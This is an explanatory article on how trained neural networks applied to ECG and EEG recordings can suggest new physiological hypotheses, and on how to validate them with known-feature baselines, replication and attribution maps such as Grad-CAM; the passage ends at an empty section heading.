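# Using trained neural networks to generate hypotheses about physiological signals, and how to validate them

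## Physiological signals, trained networks and the steps from a prediction to a finding

A physiological signal is a recording over time of a bodily process, such as the electrical activity of the heart (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) or the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Doctors have read ECGs by eye since the early twentieth century, and engineers later wrote software that measures the features doctors look for. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict diagnoses or deaths from the raw recording. A neural network is a program, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Sometimes such a network predicts better than the known features do. It may then have learned a property of the signal that nobody has described, and some researchers try to extract that property and treat it as a scientific hypothesis. Beer,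 Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) set out this goal in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* and tried it on ECGs and EEGs.

### One heartbeat on the ECG

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Heart muscle contracts when an electrical change called depolarisation sweeps through it, then returns to its resting state, or repolarises. Depolarisation moving towards an electrode produces an upward deflection on the trace, and depolarisation moving away produces a downward one (StatPearls, 2026). The same beat therefore has a different shape from each viewing direction, called a lead. The standard recording lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads. Six view the heart in a vertical plane (lead aVL does so from the left arm), and six, V1 to V6, view it horizontally from the chest.

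A normal beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of pacemaker cells in the right atrium. The impulse spreads over the two atria, the heart's upper chambers, and produces a low bump on the trace, the P wave. After a delay at the junction between the upper and lower chambers, it runs through the ventricles, the large chambers that pump blood out of the heart. This produces the QRS complex, which normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds and consists of a small dip (Q), a tall peak (R) and a second dip (S), though not every lead shows all three. The trace then stays near the baseline during the ST segment, until the ventricles repolarise and produce the T wave. The RR interval is the time from one R peak to the next.

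Atrial fibrillation, the most common serious disturbance of heart rhythm, changes two of these features at once. Disorganised impulses in the atria overwhelm the regular ones, so the P waves disappear. Only some of the impulses reach the ventricles, at unpredictable moments, so the RR intervals vary without any pattern. Doctors recognise the condition by these two signs, which makes it a convenient test case because researchers already know what a network should have learned about it.

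### A night's sleep on the EEG

An EEG records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal has no repeating unit like the heartbeat, so experts describe it largely by frequency, in waves per second (hertz). Beer and colleagues use four bands: delta (0.5 to 4 hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). These limits are conventions that differ slightly between sources. *Stages of sleep*, on the anatomy-teaching site Kenhub, extends alpha to 13 hertz.

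EEG frequency bands help distinguish the stages of sleep. An alert person's EEG is fast and low in amplitude, mostly beta, and alpha appears when the person relaxes. In N1, the lightest stage of sleep, theta waves take over. N2 adds two brief events: spindles, which are short bursts at about 12 to 14 hertz, and K-complexes, which are single large, slow deflections. In N3, the deepest stage, the EEG is mostly tall delta waves, which sleep researchers call slow waves. N1 to N3 together make up non-REM sleep, about 75% of the night according to StatPearls' *Physiology, Sleep Stages*. The rest is REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements. During REM sleep, most muscles go slack while the EEG resembles that of a waking person, which is why BRAIN AACN's *Stages of Sleep* also calls it "paradoxical sleep".

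To label a recording, a technician divides the night into 30-second epochs and assigns each a sleep stage, using the EEG and separate recordings of eye movement and muscle activity. A network that receives only the EEG therefore has to reproduce labels based partly on signals it doesn't receive.

### From a raw trace to a prediction

The older way to read such signals automatically is to compute hand-engineered features, which are quantities that experts defined in advance. For atrial fibrillation, Beer and colleagues computed eight features from the sequence of RR intervals, including the median, the standard deviation and the fraction of successive intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. They computed another seven from the window between 250 and 100 milliseconds before each R peak, where a P wave would lie. For sleep, they used the relative power in each of four frequency bands.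 A classifier built on these features cannot use anything else in the trace. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) makes the same point about conventional ECG software, which is limited to the features and rules its programmers put in.

A convolutional network starts from the trace itself. Its basic part is a filter, a short list of weights that slides along the recording. At each time t it multiplies the samples under it by the weights and adds up the results:

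y(t) = w₁·x(t) + w₂·x(t+1) + … + w_K·x(t+K−1)

The output is large where the trace resembles the filter's shape. With two weights, −1 and +1, the filter computes the difference between neighbouring samples, so it gives a large value on the steep upstroke of the R wave and a value near zero on a flat stretch. Each layer has many filters, which it applies to the outputs of the previous layer, so deeper layers respond to longer and more complicated patterns, such as a steep peak with a small bump ahead of it. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, compares the network's predictions with the correct labels, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

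In Beer and colleagues' ECG experiment, the input was a single-lead trace of 5,400 samples (60 seconds at 90 samples per second, with zeros added to shorter recordings). Twelve layers turned the trace into 512 output series, and the network averaged each series over time. The resulting 512 numbers were the learned representation of the recording, and a final layer took a weighted sum of them to produce the probability of atrial fibrillation.

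The eight RR features and the 512 learned numbers play the same role in the calculation, but only the RR features come with names and meanings that predate the model. A learned number might track the irregularity of the heartbeat, a mixture of five known features, the hum of a particular recorder, or something new.

### AUC and held-out data

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen person who has the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Shaulian and colleagues date the start of the field to a 2019 network that Attia and colleagues trained to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle from the ECG alone, which it did with an AUC of 0.93. Doctors normally diagnose this condition by ultrasound.

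That figure describes how well the network ranks people and gives little information about any one patient. At its chosen threshold, the 2019 network flagged 86.3% of people with the condition and correctly did not flag 85.7% of those without it. If 2% of 10,000 people screened had the condition, the network would flag 173 of the 200 cases and about 1,400 people without it. Only about one flag in nine would be right, even though the network's output carries real information about the condition.

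An AUC is also meaningless if it is calculated on the network's training examples, since a network with enough weights can memorise them. Researchers therefore reserve some data for testing. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) were unusually careful about this in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*. Before any analysis, they locked away a random 40% of their Swedish patients, and they did not touch these data until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. The AUC on the locked data was 0.872. They split the data by patient rather than by recording. Two ECGs from one person resemble each other, so a network tested on people from its own training set can score well by recognising individuals.

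Held-out data of this kind come from the same region and machines as the training data and were labelled in the same way, so testing on them helps detect memorisation but little else.

### The steps from prediction to mechanism

Getting from a good AUC to a finding about the body takes several more steps. Suppose, for example, that a network trained on sleep EEGs predicts which people will develop dementia within ten years.

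A high AUC on held-out data shows that the recordings contain information about later dementia, but not what that information is or even whether it concerns the brain. The EEG changes with age, so a network that only estimated age would also predict dementia fairly well.

*Someone finds a candidate pattern.* Researchers might use an attribution map, which scores each part of the recording for its supposed contribution to the output, alter recordings until the prediction changes, or compare many traces by eye. Suppose they come to think that high-risk people have fewer spindles. It is still a guess that the network uses spindles, because it might instead depend on something that tends to accompany having few spindles.

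*Researchers define the pattern in a way that anyone can apply.* For "fewer spindles", they might count the bursts between 12 and 14 hertz that last at least half a second, per minute of N2 sleep. Another laboratory can then compute this number and compare it with the outcome without the network. However, the number may capture only part of what the network had learned, and may predict the outcome much less well.

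*The pattern is not an artefact.* An artefact is a component of the recording that does not come from the process the recording is meant to measure. For example, one memory clinic's amplifiers might dampen everything above 12 hertz, and that clinic might see the patients at highest risk, which would make spindles look sparser in those patients. Ruling this out shows that the spindles really are sparser, but not whether their sparseness adds anything to what doctors already know.

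*It carries independent information*, meaning that it helps predict the outcome even when a stated set of known features is already used. Spindles become rarer with age, so the spindle count might predict dementia only because it reflects age. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model that already includes age and the other known features predicts better when the spindle count is added. An improvement shows only that the count adds information to those features, and a feature left out of the model could still explain the result.

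*The association repeats in new data*, preferably from other hospitals, machines and populations. This makes it unlikely that the association was an accident of one dataset, but it does not rule out a confounder, a variable that influences both the signal and the outcome, if that variable works the same way everywhere. For example, if doctors in every country prescribed a drug that suppresses spindles to people with early memory trouble, the same association would appear each time.

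*Someone proposes a mechanism and tests it.* The test needs a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, ideally about the result of an intervention. For example, if loss of spindles contributes to dementia, restoring them should slow the decline. A successful test would explain why the pattern predicts the outcome, though the mechanism could still be one of several.

The order of these steps is flexible. A team may test its network in other countries before it has any idea what the pattern is, and a clumsy definition often improves after the first replication. But a gap in any step weakens every step that depends on it, and a striking proposal about mechanism cannot make up for a missing check for artefacts.

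### An older case: the Brugada ECG

Cardiologists went through much the same sequence long before neural networks. In 1986 Pedro Brugada saw a small boy from Poland who had repeatedly lost consciousness and whose sister had died suddenly. The boy's ECG showed an ST segment well above the baseline in leads V1 to V3, and Brugada linked this pattern to sudden death. Two physicians had already described it in 1953, according to the chronology in *Brugada Disease* (Perez Riera, Schapachnik and Ferreira, 2003), but the profession had taken it for a harmless variant.

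Pedro and his brother Josep did not publish their report on eight such patients until 1992. All eight had survived repeated episodes of near-fatal arrhythmia. *Right bundle branch block, persistent ST segment elevation and sudden cardiac death* excluded the known explanations for a raised ST segment, such as disturbed blood salts and poor blood supply to the heart, and reported normal tissue in the four hearts that doctors had sampled. It said only that the pattern's "causes remain unknown."

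Larger samples confirmed part of the first description but showed that the elevation, called "persistent" in the original title, comes and goes. *Brugada Syndrome* (Brugada, Brugada and Brugada, 2001) covered 334 patients. Of 111 people who had the pattern without symptoms, 16 had an arrhythmic event during an average follow-up of 27 months. The current definition is an elevation of at least 0.2 millivolts in V1 and V2, with a particular downward-curving shape, followed by an inverted T wave.

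Early evidence for a mechanism came in 1998, when Chen and colleagues found mutations in SCN5A, the gene for the heart's main sodium channel, in some of the affected families. When they put the mutant genes into frog eggs, the channels were fewer or closed too fast. Drugs that block sodium channels also bring out the pattern in people whose ECG looks normal at rest. But *Brugada Syndrome* (Griffiths, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that rare variants of this gene turn up in only about 20% of cases, and cardiologists still disagree about whether the main fault is in depolarisation or repolarisation. Martini, who belonged to a group in Padua that published a similar case before the Brugadas' 1992 paper, argues in *The History of the Precordial Early Repolarization and Sudden Death Syndrome* (2026) that the cause is small structural defects in the right ventricle. Forty years after the boy's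 ECG, the association is secure enough to guide treatment, though its cause is still not fully explained.

Obermeyer and colleagues cite this history as the model for their own work, but they point out that a network produces a risk score rather than a strange trace like the one Brugada could show to a colleague. With only a score, "there is no curious ECG feature to inspect" until someone works out how to extract one.

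## Why a network's learned features might be discoveries, and how many are already known

Taking apart a risk score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues built is only worthwhile if there is some reason to think that something new lies behind it. The usual reason is that the network beats the known features. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A network that takes the raw signal as input predicts the outcome better than a model built on the known features.
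2. The signal therefore holds information about the outcome that the known features lack.
3. Researchers can isolate that information as a pattern they can describe.
4. The pattern reflects the body, and not the recording or the particular sample of patients.

Any of these premises can fail even if the ones before it hold. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, give an example from knee X-rays. In 2021 Pierson and colleagues trained a network that predicts a patient's pain from the X-ray better than clinicians can. The image evidently shows damage that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers could not isolate it, so the argument stops at premise 2. Premise 4 fails if, for example, the network has learned to recognise one hospital's recorder.

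For ECGs, premise 1 only weakly supports premise 2, but the inference seems so natural that it is easy to overlook.

### The general case, and a courtroom example

Ludwig and Mullainathan are economists, but their argument covers any rich body of data, including time series. They point out that researchers test ideas by strict rules but come up with them informally, by noticing something in data or in remembered experience. An algorithm can do part of this noticing, and it can pick up patterns that no person would. However, people can only apply a finding to a new situation if they understand it, and they can't understand a network from its millions of weights.

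Their worked example is American judges' decisions to jail defendants or release them before trial. The data cover 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020, and judges detained a little under a quarter of the defendants. One model used the written record (the charge, earlier convictions, age and gender), and a convolutional network used only the pixels of the mug shot. A model combining both had an AUC of 0.780, and the mug shot alone gave 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the mug shot alone achieves 0.125 of the 0.280 improvement over guessing, or 45% of the predictable signal. The share is about 27% when measured by R², the proportion of the variation in a quantity that a model explains. The network predicts what judges do, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that faces predict crime.

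They then asked whether the network had only rediscovered what people already know about faces. Their list of known features included gender, age, race, skin tone and four traits from psychology, such as how dominant or trustworthy a face looks. They also paid volunteers to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, because such guesses capture things that people can recognise without being able to name them. Together, the known features and the guesses explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

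The other 78% may not all be a discovery, because some of it could be the network's own error, meaning variation in its predictions that has nothing to do with judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore tested how well each set of variables predicted the judges' actual decisions. The known features without the guesses had an R² of 0.016, the network's prediction 0.033, and everything together 0.038. Adding all the known features and the guesses lowered the weight on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62. The judges' decisions were hard to predict with any of these, but the network's prediction did contain information about them that the list of known features lacked.

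To find out what it was, they generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. People who compared real mug shots picked the detained defendant only 51.4% of the time. With the artificial pairs, and feedback after each one, they reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them then said the faces differed in how well-groomed they looked. In a second round, with pairs matched on grooming, about 22% of a new group named a heavy or full face. The study used outside viewers because researchers who interpret such pairs themselves may project their own ideas onto them, as people do with inkblots.

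Separate raters scored real mug shots for both traits, and both were associated with judges' decisions. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced, with heavier-faced defendants detained less often. When the researchers asked 15 people at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, nobody mentioned either trait. But the two traits raised the explained share of the network's predictions only from 22% to 27%, so most of what the network had learned remained undescribed.

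This procedure produces a correlation that people can put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan insist that "hypothesis generation is not hypothesis testing", and they think the two need different data. Generating hypotheses benefits from as many varied sources as possible, because an algorithm can only find signals in the data it receives, whereas a test varies one factor while holding everything else constant. In a small experiment they ran, volunteers playing the judge detained less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. But only a field experiment could settle whether grooming changes real judges' decisions.

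The same reasoning applies to physiology, but a network trained on ECGs is more likely to have learned a feature that experts already know. Cardiologists have been naming parts of the ECG for over a century, whereas few people had studied how mug shots influence judges.

### What else can produce a performance gap

Researchers compute the known features z from the raw recording x, so x holds at least as much information about the outcome as z. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that x holds more. Establishing this would require comparing the network with the best possible prediction from z. But researchers compare it with one particular model of z, often a simple one. If that model uses the features poorly, the network can predict better without having found anything new.

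The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, is a good illustration because it shortens as the heart speeds up. Doctors correct for this, most often with Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT / √RR

Here RR is in seconds. At 60 beats a minute (RR = 1), a QT interval of 400 milliseconds stays at 400, which is normal. At 100 beats a minute (RR = 0.6), it becomes 516, which is long. A linear model adds weighted values of QT and RR, so it can only approximate this ratio. A network that had learned the ratio would do better, using only two intervals that every ECG machine prints. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* cites a similar clinical example. A model that combined conventional ECG measurements identified acute coronary syndrome without a raised ST segment (a form of sudden poor blood supply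 to the heart) better than an interpretation based mainly on the ST segment.

A gap can also come from measuring a known feature more accurately. Suppose that T-wave height explains 20% of the variation in an outcome, and that the software measures it with a random error whose variance is a quarter of the true variance between patients. The recorded height then explains only 20% × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 16%. A network that measured the height without error would recover the missing four percentage points, which would look like new information. This is a realistic worry, since *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* describes a network that estimated standard ECG measurements with low error and outperformed cardiologists by a large margin.

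The comparison may also have left out a feature that cardiologists already know. In all these cases the network may still be the better diagnostic tool, but it hasn't revealed anything new about the heart.

### Networks that estimate age and sex

Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, measured how far known features can account for what two existing networks from the Mayo Clinic do. One estimates a patient's age and the other the patient's sex, neither of which doctors can tell from an ECG. Each network reduces the ECG to 640 learned numbers before producing its answer.

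The team took 100,000 ECGs that were independent of the networks' training data. For each one, the recording software supplied 245 measurements, such as the heights, widths and areas of the waves. The team fitted "student models" on half of the ECGs to predict each network's output from these measurements, then tested them on the other half. A linear student explained 57.1% of the variation in the age network's output and 49.4% in the sex network's. A small neural network with two hidden layers, using the same measurements, explained 70.2% and 68.5%. (The paper's discussion section swaps these last two figures.) Combining the known features in more complex ways therefore explained another 13 percentage points of the variation for age and 19 for sex.

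The study also did the reverse, using the 640 learned numbers to predict each measurement. For the age network, this worked well for the average RR interval (R² of 0.84) and the maximum height of the R wave (0.82), but badly for the duration of the T wave (0.29 at best). The RR interval result is odd, because heart rate had practically no correlation with age in these patients. The network might use heart rate to interpret other intervals, as Bazett's formula does, or the information might just be a by-product of the filters. So finding a feature among the learned numbers is poor evidence that the network's prediction depends on it, and this would also be true of a new feature.

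Attia and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on features that people recognise, and that novel features contribute to their better performance. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on the roughly 30% of the output that the students could not explain. The team offers three possible explanations for that remainder, of which only the first would be a discovery: signal components that experts perceive only as an overall impression, if at all; known features defined too loosely to work well; and false associations from the training data.

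The unexplained share may also overstate how much is new. The explained share rose by more than a fifth for both networks when the team swapped one student for another, and there is no evidence that a two-layer network is the best possible student. The software also measured a single averaged beat, which removes the differences between beats. An irregular rhythm or an occasional extra beat would therefore count as unexplained, though cardiologists know both well.

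The students predicted the network's output, not the patient's true age or sex. That was a sensible choice for explaining the network, but some of the output they left unexplained may be the network's own error. Ludwig and Mullainathan dealt with this problem by returning to the judges' decisions. The equivalent here would be to test whether the unexplained part of the age network's output helps predict patients' true ages, which the students' R² figures don't show.

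Sparse autoencoders now let researchers take a finer inventory of learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the learned numbers for each recording as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *CADENCE* (2026) uses one to identify the physiological concepts in an ECG foundation model, a network trained for use across many tasks. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) evaluates such dictionaries by how faithfully they reproduce the original numbers, whether single entries match known clinical measurements, and whether the same entries come back when the procedure starts from different random values. An entry that matches no clinical measurement might be a candidate pattern, but it would be hard to take seriously if it appeared in only one run.

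### Simple models for a weak left ventricle

A more direct test of the objection is to make the best possible use of the known features and measure how much of the gap remains. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, did this for the task that started the field, detecting a weakly pumping left ventricle from the ECG. The ejection fraction is the share of the ventricle's blood that it pumps out with each beat, and they counted anything below 35% as low.

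They paired 40,994 ECGs from Stanford with ultrasound scans taken within two weeks, and split them by patient. The test set had 11,518 patients, 1,119 of them with a low ejection fraction. Their neural network closely followed the design of the 2019 network by Attia's group and did about as well, with an AUC of 0.94. They compared it with models whose only inputs came from the 555 measurements that the ECG machine's software produces. The most elaborate of these models was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort patients by a series of cut-offs.

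They also cut the list down to five measurements that a doctor can read off the trace: the height of the T wave in lead aVR, the duration of the QRS complex in V3, the depth of its lowest point in V3, the corrected QT interval and the heart rate. They tested further on two outside datasets, one from Columbia's medical centre in New York and the other from the UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy volunteers. The AUCs were as follows.

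| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-wave height in aVR alone | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Five measurements, linear | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five measurements, random forest | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 555 measurements, linear | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| 555 measurements, random forest | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Neural network on the raw trace | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

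On the Stanford data, the forest with 555 measurements came within 0.02 of the network. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), but the confidence intervals, 0.91 to 0.93 for the forest and 0.93 to 0.94 for the network, barely touch, so a small real difference seems more likely than none. Few doctors would ever look at some of the 555 measurements, such as the largest angle of the T wave through a horizontal plane, so calling them all known features is a stretch. But people defined them in advance, and a network that learned one of them would not have found a new property of the signal.

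One of the more interesting results is that the height of the T wave in lead aVR, measured without a network, reached an AUC of 0.77 on its own. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians often ignore that lead completely, so a search through old measurements can evidently turn up neglected information too.

The outside data are harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues conclude that simpler models generalize better between hospitals, and in the UK Biobank they clearly did, with the network falling to 0.72 (0.74 in the paper's text), well below the five-measurement models. At Columbia, however, the network lost 0.06 and the five-measurement models lost 0.06 and 0.07, so the network kept its whole lead over them. The team suspect that the UK Biobank processes its signals differently, but they could not identify how, even though they tried eight ways of preparing the data and reported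 the best. The UK Biobank also had only 96 people with a low ejection fraction, so all of its figures are uncertain. The biggest gap in the table is that the 555 measurements were not available at either outside site, so we cannot tell from this study whether the strongest known-feature model would have kept up with the network at Columbia.

The result does not extend to every task. A network can detect signs of intermittent atrial fibrillation in an ECG recorded while the rhythm is normal, and Hughes and colleagues point out that an earlier model based on simple measurements did far worse at this. The known features seem to cover nearly everything for one outcome and much less for another, so the comparison has to be made separately for each outcome.

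### How much there is to find

A performance gap, then, is a reason to go looking, and with a strong enough comparison it also gives a rough idea of how much there is to find. Economists have a measure for this. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines the completeness of a theory as the share of the predictable variation that it captures. The formula, as *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) gives it, is in words:

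completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

A value of 0 means the theory is no better than the naive guess, and 1 means nothing remains to explain. For comparison, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that a standard model of how people learn in a repeated game was only about 30% complete.

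If we use AUC in place of error, much as in the courtroom study, and treat the network's prediction as the best achievable, the forest with 555 measurements is (0.92 − 0.5) / (0.94 − 0.5), or about 95%, complete. The network's AUC is 0.08 higher than that of the linear model with five measurements. Using a forest on the same five measurements closes 0.02 of that gap, and adding the other 550 measurements closes another 0.04. Only the remaining 0.02, a quarter of the gap, might reflect new information, and the confidence intervals are consistent with anything from zero to about 0.03.

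This estimate could be too low, because a better network might find more in the signal, or too high, because a better model of the known features might leave less unexplained. Beer and colleagues instead tried to remove the known features from what the network learns, so that any remaining predictive power must come from something else.

A small gap can also hide an important pattern, such as the rare and decisive one that Brugada found, because AUC is an average over all patients. Suppose that 2% of the people with a disease have a pattern that never occurs in anyone else, and that the known features already rank these people above 92% of healthy people on average. Recognising the pattern would rank them above all healthy people, but it would raise the AUC by only 0.02 × 0.08, or 0.0016, which no one would notice in a table of results.

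So it makes sense to look at individual cases as well as averages. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes how research on strategic games has done this, by studying the games that the algorithm predicted correctly and the theory did not. For the ejection fraction, the equivalent cases would be patients with a weak ventricle whom the network ranks high and the forest ranks low. The Stanford test set had 1,119 patients with a weak ventricle, so a cardiologist could read every disputed trace.

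## What maps of important signal regions can and cannot show

A cardiologist reading a disputed trace still cannot tell which part of it affected the network's score. Researchers usually address this with an attribution map, which scores the importance of each part of the trace and shows the scores as colours over it, typically from blue for unimportant to red for important. Free software can produce a dozen kinds of map, and at least two groups have reported a new ECG feature based on the regions a map marked in red.

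### The class activation map

The simplest kind suits networks that, like the one Beer and colleagues trained, end by averaging each output series (or channel) over time and taking a weighted sum. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that these two steps can trade places. They worked with images, but the algebra is the same for a time series. Let f_k(t) be the activation of channel k at time t, T the number of time points, and w_k the weight of channel k for the class of interest, such as atrial fibrillation. The score for that class, before the network converts it to a probability, is

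S = Σ_k w_k · (1/T) Σ_t f_k(t)

Since both operations are sums, the order doesn't matter:

S = (1/T) Σ_t M(t), where M(t) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(t)

M(t) is the class activation map. At each moment it adds up the channels' activations, each multiplied by its class weight, and its average over time is exactly the score. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the division by T, which changes only the scale. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) keeps it.)

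Here is a small example with two channels and five time points:

| | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Map | 0 | 2 | 7 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

At the third moment, the map's value is 2×4 − 1×1 = 7, which raises the score for atrial fibrillation. At the fourth, the value is −3, which lowers it. The channel averages give a score of 2×1 − 1×1 = 1, the same as the average of the map.

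This division of the score is exact for the last layer's activations, but each activation depends on a whole stretch of the trace. In Beer and colleagues' network, the filters in nine of the blocks have gaps between their weights, and the gaps double from block to block. The published design implies that a single activation depends on about 45 seconds of signal, so a red patch over one R peak could reflect the irregularity of dozens of surrounding heartbeats.

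### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency measures how much the score S would change if one sample x(t) of the recording rose very slightly while everything else stayed the same. The map is ∂S/∂x(t), though many versions drop the sign.

A saliency map measures how sensitive the score is to each sample, which can differ from how much each sample contributes to the score. Suppose each recording has two samples and the score is S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The saliency map is then (3, 0.5) for every recording. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 10, the entire score of 5 comes from x₂, but the map gives x₁ six times the weight of x₂.

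Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes this example, giving (0, 5). Several popular methods refine that product. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference signal, usually a flat line, to the real recording, then multiplies that average by the difference between the recording and the reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn.

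On an ECG, the multiplication also produces values close to zero wherever the trace lies on the baseline, because the input there is close to zero, however much the network depends on that stretch. A normal ST segment lies near the baseline, and doctors check that it does. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar effect in leads V5 and V6, where gradient-based maps dipped as the trace approached zero in the middle of a region the network otherwise seemed to use. The same maps gave low scores to the long, low T wave.

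Grad-CAM extends the class activation map to networks without the averaging step at the end. It replaces the weight w_k with the average gradient of the score with respect to channel k, and sets negative results to zero:

α_k = (1/T) Σ_t ∂S/∂f_k(t)

G(t) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · f_k(t))

In the example above, the average gradients are 2/5 and −1/5, which gives the map 0, 0.4, 1.4, 0, 0. This is the class activation map divided by five, with the two moments that counted against the diagnosis set to zero. A related method, guided backpropagation, computes a saliency map but discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that saliency map by the Grad-CAM map.

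### Averaging over thousands of beats

A map of one recording is noisy, and anyone choosing which maps to show can easily pick those that look sensible. Because the heartbeat repeats, researchers can line up the maps of many beats and average them. Beer and colleagues aligned each map to the R peak, rescaled it to the range 0 to 1, and averaged 3,839 beats from the test recordings with atrial fibrillation. If the noise in each map were independent, averaging would reduce it by a factor of √3839, or about 62, but beats from the same person are surely not independent. Researchers can also align maps to an event in another signal. For sleep, Beer and colleagues aligned the EEG maps to eye movements recorded by separate electrodes.

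For each condition, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) averaged saliency maps from the 100 ECGs with the most confident predictions, from 300 milliseconds before each R peak to 500 milliseconds after it. For an old infarction in the front wall of the heart, the highest scores were in leads V1 and V2, between the start of the QRS complex and the R peak. This is close to where cardiologists look for the abnormal Q waves that such an infarction leaves.

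To check that the peaks in their averages were real, Beer and colleagues spoiled the alignment by shifting each landmark by a random amount, then averaged again. They repeated this with larger and larger shifts. If an average has a bump 100 milliseconds wide at the R peak, random shifts of up to 500 milliseconds would spread it out and reduce it to about a fifth of its height. A bump unrelated to the R peak would not respond in this way. The peaks in their averages did flatten as the shifts grew.

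The jitter check shows the map is tied to the landmark, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything there. The R peak is the largest and steepest deflection in the beat, so even an untrained network would probably respond to it at the same point in every beat, and jitter would flatten its average map too. Rescaling also gives a nearly flat map with one tiny bump as much weight as a map with a tall one.

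Aligning ECGs to the R peak also leaves some other features misaligned. The T wave comes sooner after the R peak when the heart beats faster, so averaging across patients with different heart rates blurs it. A narrow peak near the QRS complex and a low hump over the T wave in the averaged map may therefore come from activations of equal height.

### The downslope of the R wave

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, which Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues published in 2021, is the best-known attempt to derive a finding from a map. They trained networks for eight tasks on ECGs from 8,939 people in one Danish population study and tested them on 6,667 people in another. Seven tasks were standard measurements, such as the QT interval and R-wave height. The eighth was to tell women from men, which the network did with 89% accuracy.

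For the measurements, a version of Grad-CAM mostly marked the right places: the top of the wave for its height, and the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave for the QT interval. For sex, it marked the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave. The team presented this as new insight into the heart's electrical behaviour.

In the first of two follow-up tests, they replaced each wave in turn with a straight line. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.5% without the P wave, 79.8% without the T wave and 62.4% without the QRS complex. This is good evidence that the network needs the QRS complex, but it doesn't show that the downslope in particular matters. The T wave also seems to matter more than the map suggests.

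The other was a logistic regression, a simple model that predicted sex from QRS duration and the heights and timings of the R and S waves, which together determine the downslope. It reached 73%, compared with 69% for QRS duration alone, so the extra measurements closed 4 of the 20 percentage points between QRS duration and the network. By AUC, they closed a third of the gap (0.72 for QRS duration, 0.80 for the regression and 0.96 for the network). The regression did not test the downslope separately from the heights and timings. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that the downslope is probably not the only source of information, and most of the information the network uses to predict sex remains undescribed.

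Six of the team later returned to the question with new colleagues in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023). They trained a different network to predict sex, using the German dataset PTB-XL, and made Grad-CAM maps for 919 ECGs that it had classified correctly. Two doctors examined a sample of the maps, including those for the 15 normal ECGs with the most confident predictions. Neither could find a part of the waveform that the maps marked consistently. Even within one recording, most maps did not mark the same part of each QRS complex. The doctors trusted the network less after seeing the maps.

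This replication is weak evidence either way. The new network was right only 74% of the time, had trained on 5,000 ECGs, and took the full ten seconds as input, whereas the 2021 study's maps for sex showed a single averaged beat. Neither doctor's stated experience was in cardiology. Still, if the downslope were the main difference between men's and women's ECGs, we would expect the maps to show some trace of it.

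Almost entirely dark blue maps made up 93.3% of the women's maps, compared with 60% of the men's. The doctors suggested that the network had learned male patterns and classified everything else as female. In that case, Grad-CAM could produce such blank maps because it removes all evidence against the class it is explaining.

### The start of the QRS complex in long QT syndrome

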